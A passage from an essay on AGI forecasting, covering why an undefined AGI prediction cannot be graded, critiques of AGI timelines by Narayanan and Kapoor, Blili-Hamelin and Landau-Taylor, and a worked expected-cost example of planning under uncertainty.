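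Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, argues that nobody will be able to grade the AGI 2027 prediction. At the end of 2027, some people will say that AGI has arrived, others will say it hasn't, and neither side will be able to prove the other wrong. Lee contrasts this with one of the previous year's predictions, that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that spending on advertising aimed at such agents would reach $5 billion. The report graded that prediction as a miss. Because the prediction included numbers, readers could learn from the miss that people had started to shop through AI agents, but not yet on that scale.

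Readers have begun to supply the definition of AGI that the report leaves out. The Hong Kong outlet etnet, in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* (2026), wrote that the report predicts AI will exceed the broad level of human intelligence in 2027, and called the prediction extremely confident. Someone who took AGI to mean a good office assistant would think the same prediction fairly likely to come true.

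Lee also gives the case for leaving AGI undefined. Whoever picks a definition largely picks the date, so it may be more honest to leave the term undefined than to pretend that the chosen definition is neutral. The prediction may also be more of a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement. But Benaich could have acknowledged the lack of agreement and still written "AGI, by which I mean …", leaving readers free to disagree with him. Without a definition, nobody can show that his prediction was wrong, or really that it was right.

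Grading a prediction can require judgment even when its terms are defined. Another of the report's earlier predictions was that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, people disagreed about their significance, and the report called the prediction a partial hit. This disagreement was still far narrower than the one over AGI, because everyone knew which discoveries were in dispute.

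### Should people stop asking?

Some critics think better wording won't help because the date isn't worth knowing. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no level of ability at which AI suddenly transforms the economy. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose arrival was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They think AI changes the world only as companies build products with it and people change how they work, a process the two expect to take decades. So they see no reason for businesses or governments to change their plans on the day a company announces that it has built AGI.

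This is a good argument against treating an announcement as an emergency. It is a weaker argument against forecasting, because slow effects still start at some time, and it matters whether they start in 2030 or 2060. It also depends on how AI develops. If AI systems that can do AI research speed up their own improvement, as the AI Futures Project expects, then reaching a particular level of ability could matter a great deal before most businesses adopt the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress will work this way. People who disagree with them have a reason to keep asking for a date, though perhaps for automated AI research rather than AGI.

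In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They also argue that it makes value choices, such as which abilities count and whom the technology should serve, look like technical ones. They recommend that researchers pursue more specific and more varied goals, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. Their criticism is about research policy, but it also applies to forecasting, because asking when AGI will arrive can suggest that there is one destination and that everyone is already on the way to it. Forecasters can reply that predicting AGI doesn't mean wanting it, just as epidemiologists predict epidemics without wanting them, but this reply is less convincing from a company raising money to build AGI.

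Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *Against AGI Timelines* criticizes the forecasts themselves. He accepts that AGI is probably possible and could be very dangerous, but he thinks the arguments for those claims don't help predict when anyone will build it. He argues that nobody can say how long the missing discoveries will take because nobody knows what they are, and that people should admit this. Bengio said something similar about precise dates for superintelligence. Careful forecasters did no better than simple trends on short-term AI questions, which gives this view some support.

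The usual reply is that some decisions can't wait for a better question. Building power stations, training a generation of doctors or changing a pension system can take a decade or more, and the people in charge have to assume something about AI when they start. If they refuse to make a forecast, they will probably make one implicitly by assuming that nothing changes.

A rough figure is often enough for this. Suppose a government would need ten years to set up income support for people whose jobs machines take over. Preparing costs $1 billion, and being unprepared would cost $20 billion if machines can do most office work ten years from now. The government should prepare if the chance of that is above 5%, because 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion. An official who thinks the chance is 10% and one who thinks it is 60% should make the same decision. They could also disagree about what "most office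 work" means, as long as the chance is above 5% on every reasonable reading. Even an official who agrees with Landau-Taylor can't use "I don't know" as a reason to do nothing, unless she is confident that the chance is below 5%.

If preparing cost $6 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 30%, and the two officials would disagree about what to do. They would then need to say more carefully what they were predicting and why. They would still not need to define AGI, because the decision concerns office work. A government worried about AI systems that design their own successors would need to forecast a different date, and so would a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train.

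Lee suggests that individuals replace the question of when AGI will arrive with two they can answer by observation: what share of their own tasks AI completes without anyone having to check the result, and how much that share changes in six months. These are much better questions for someone deciding what to learn this year. They are less helpful to an 18-year-old choosing a profession that takes ten years of training, who has to guess how long the trend will continue.
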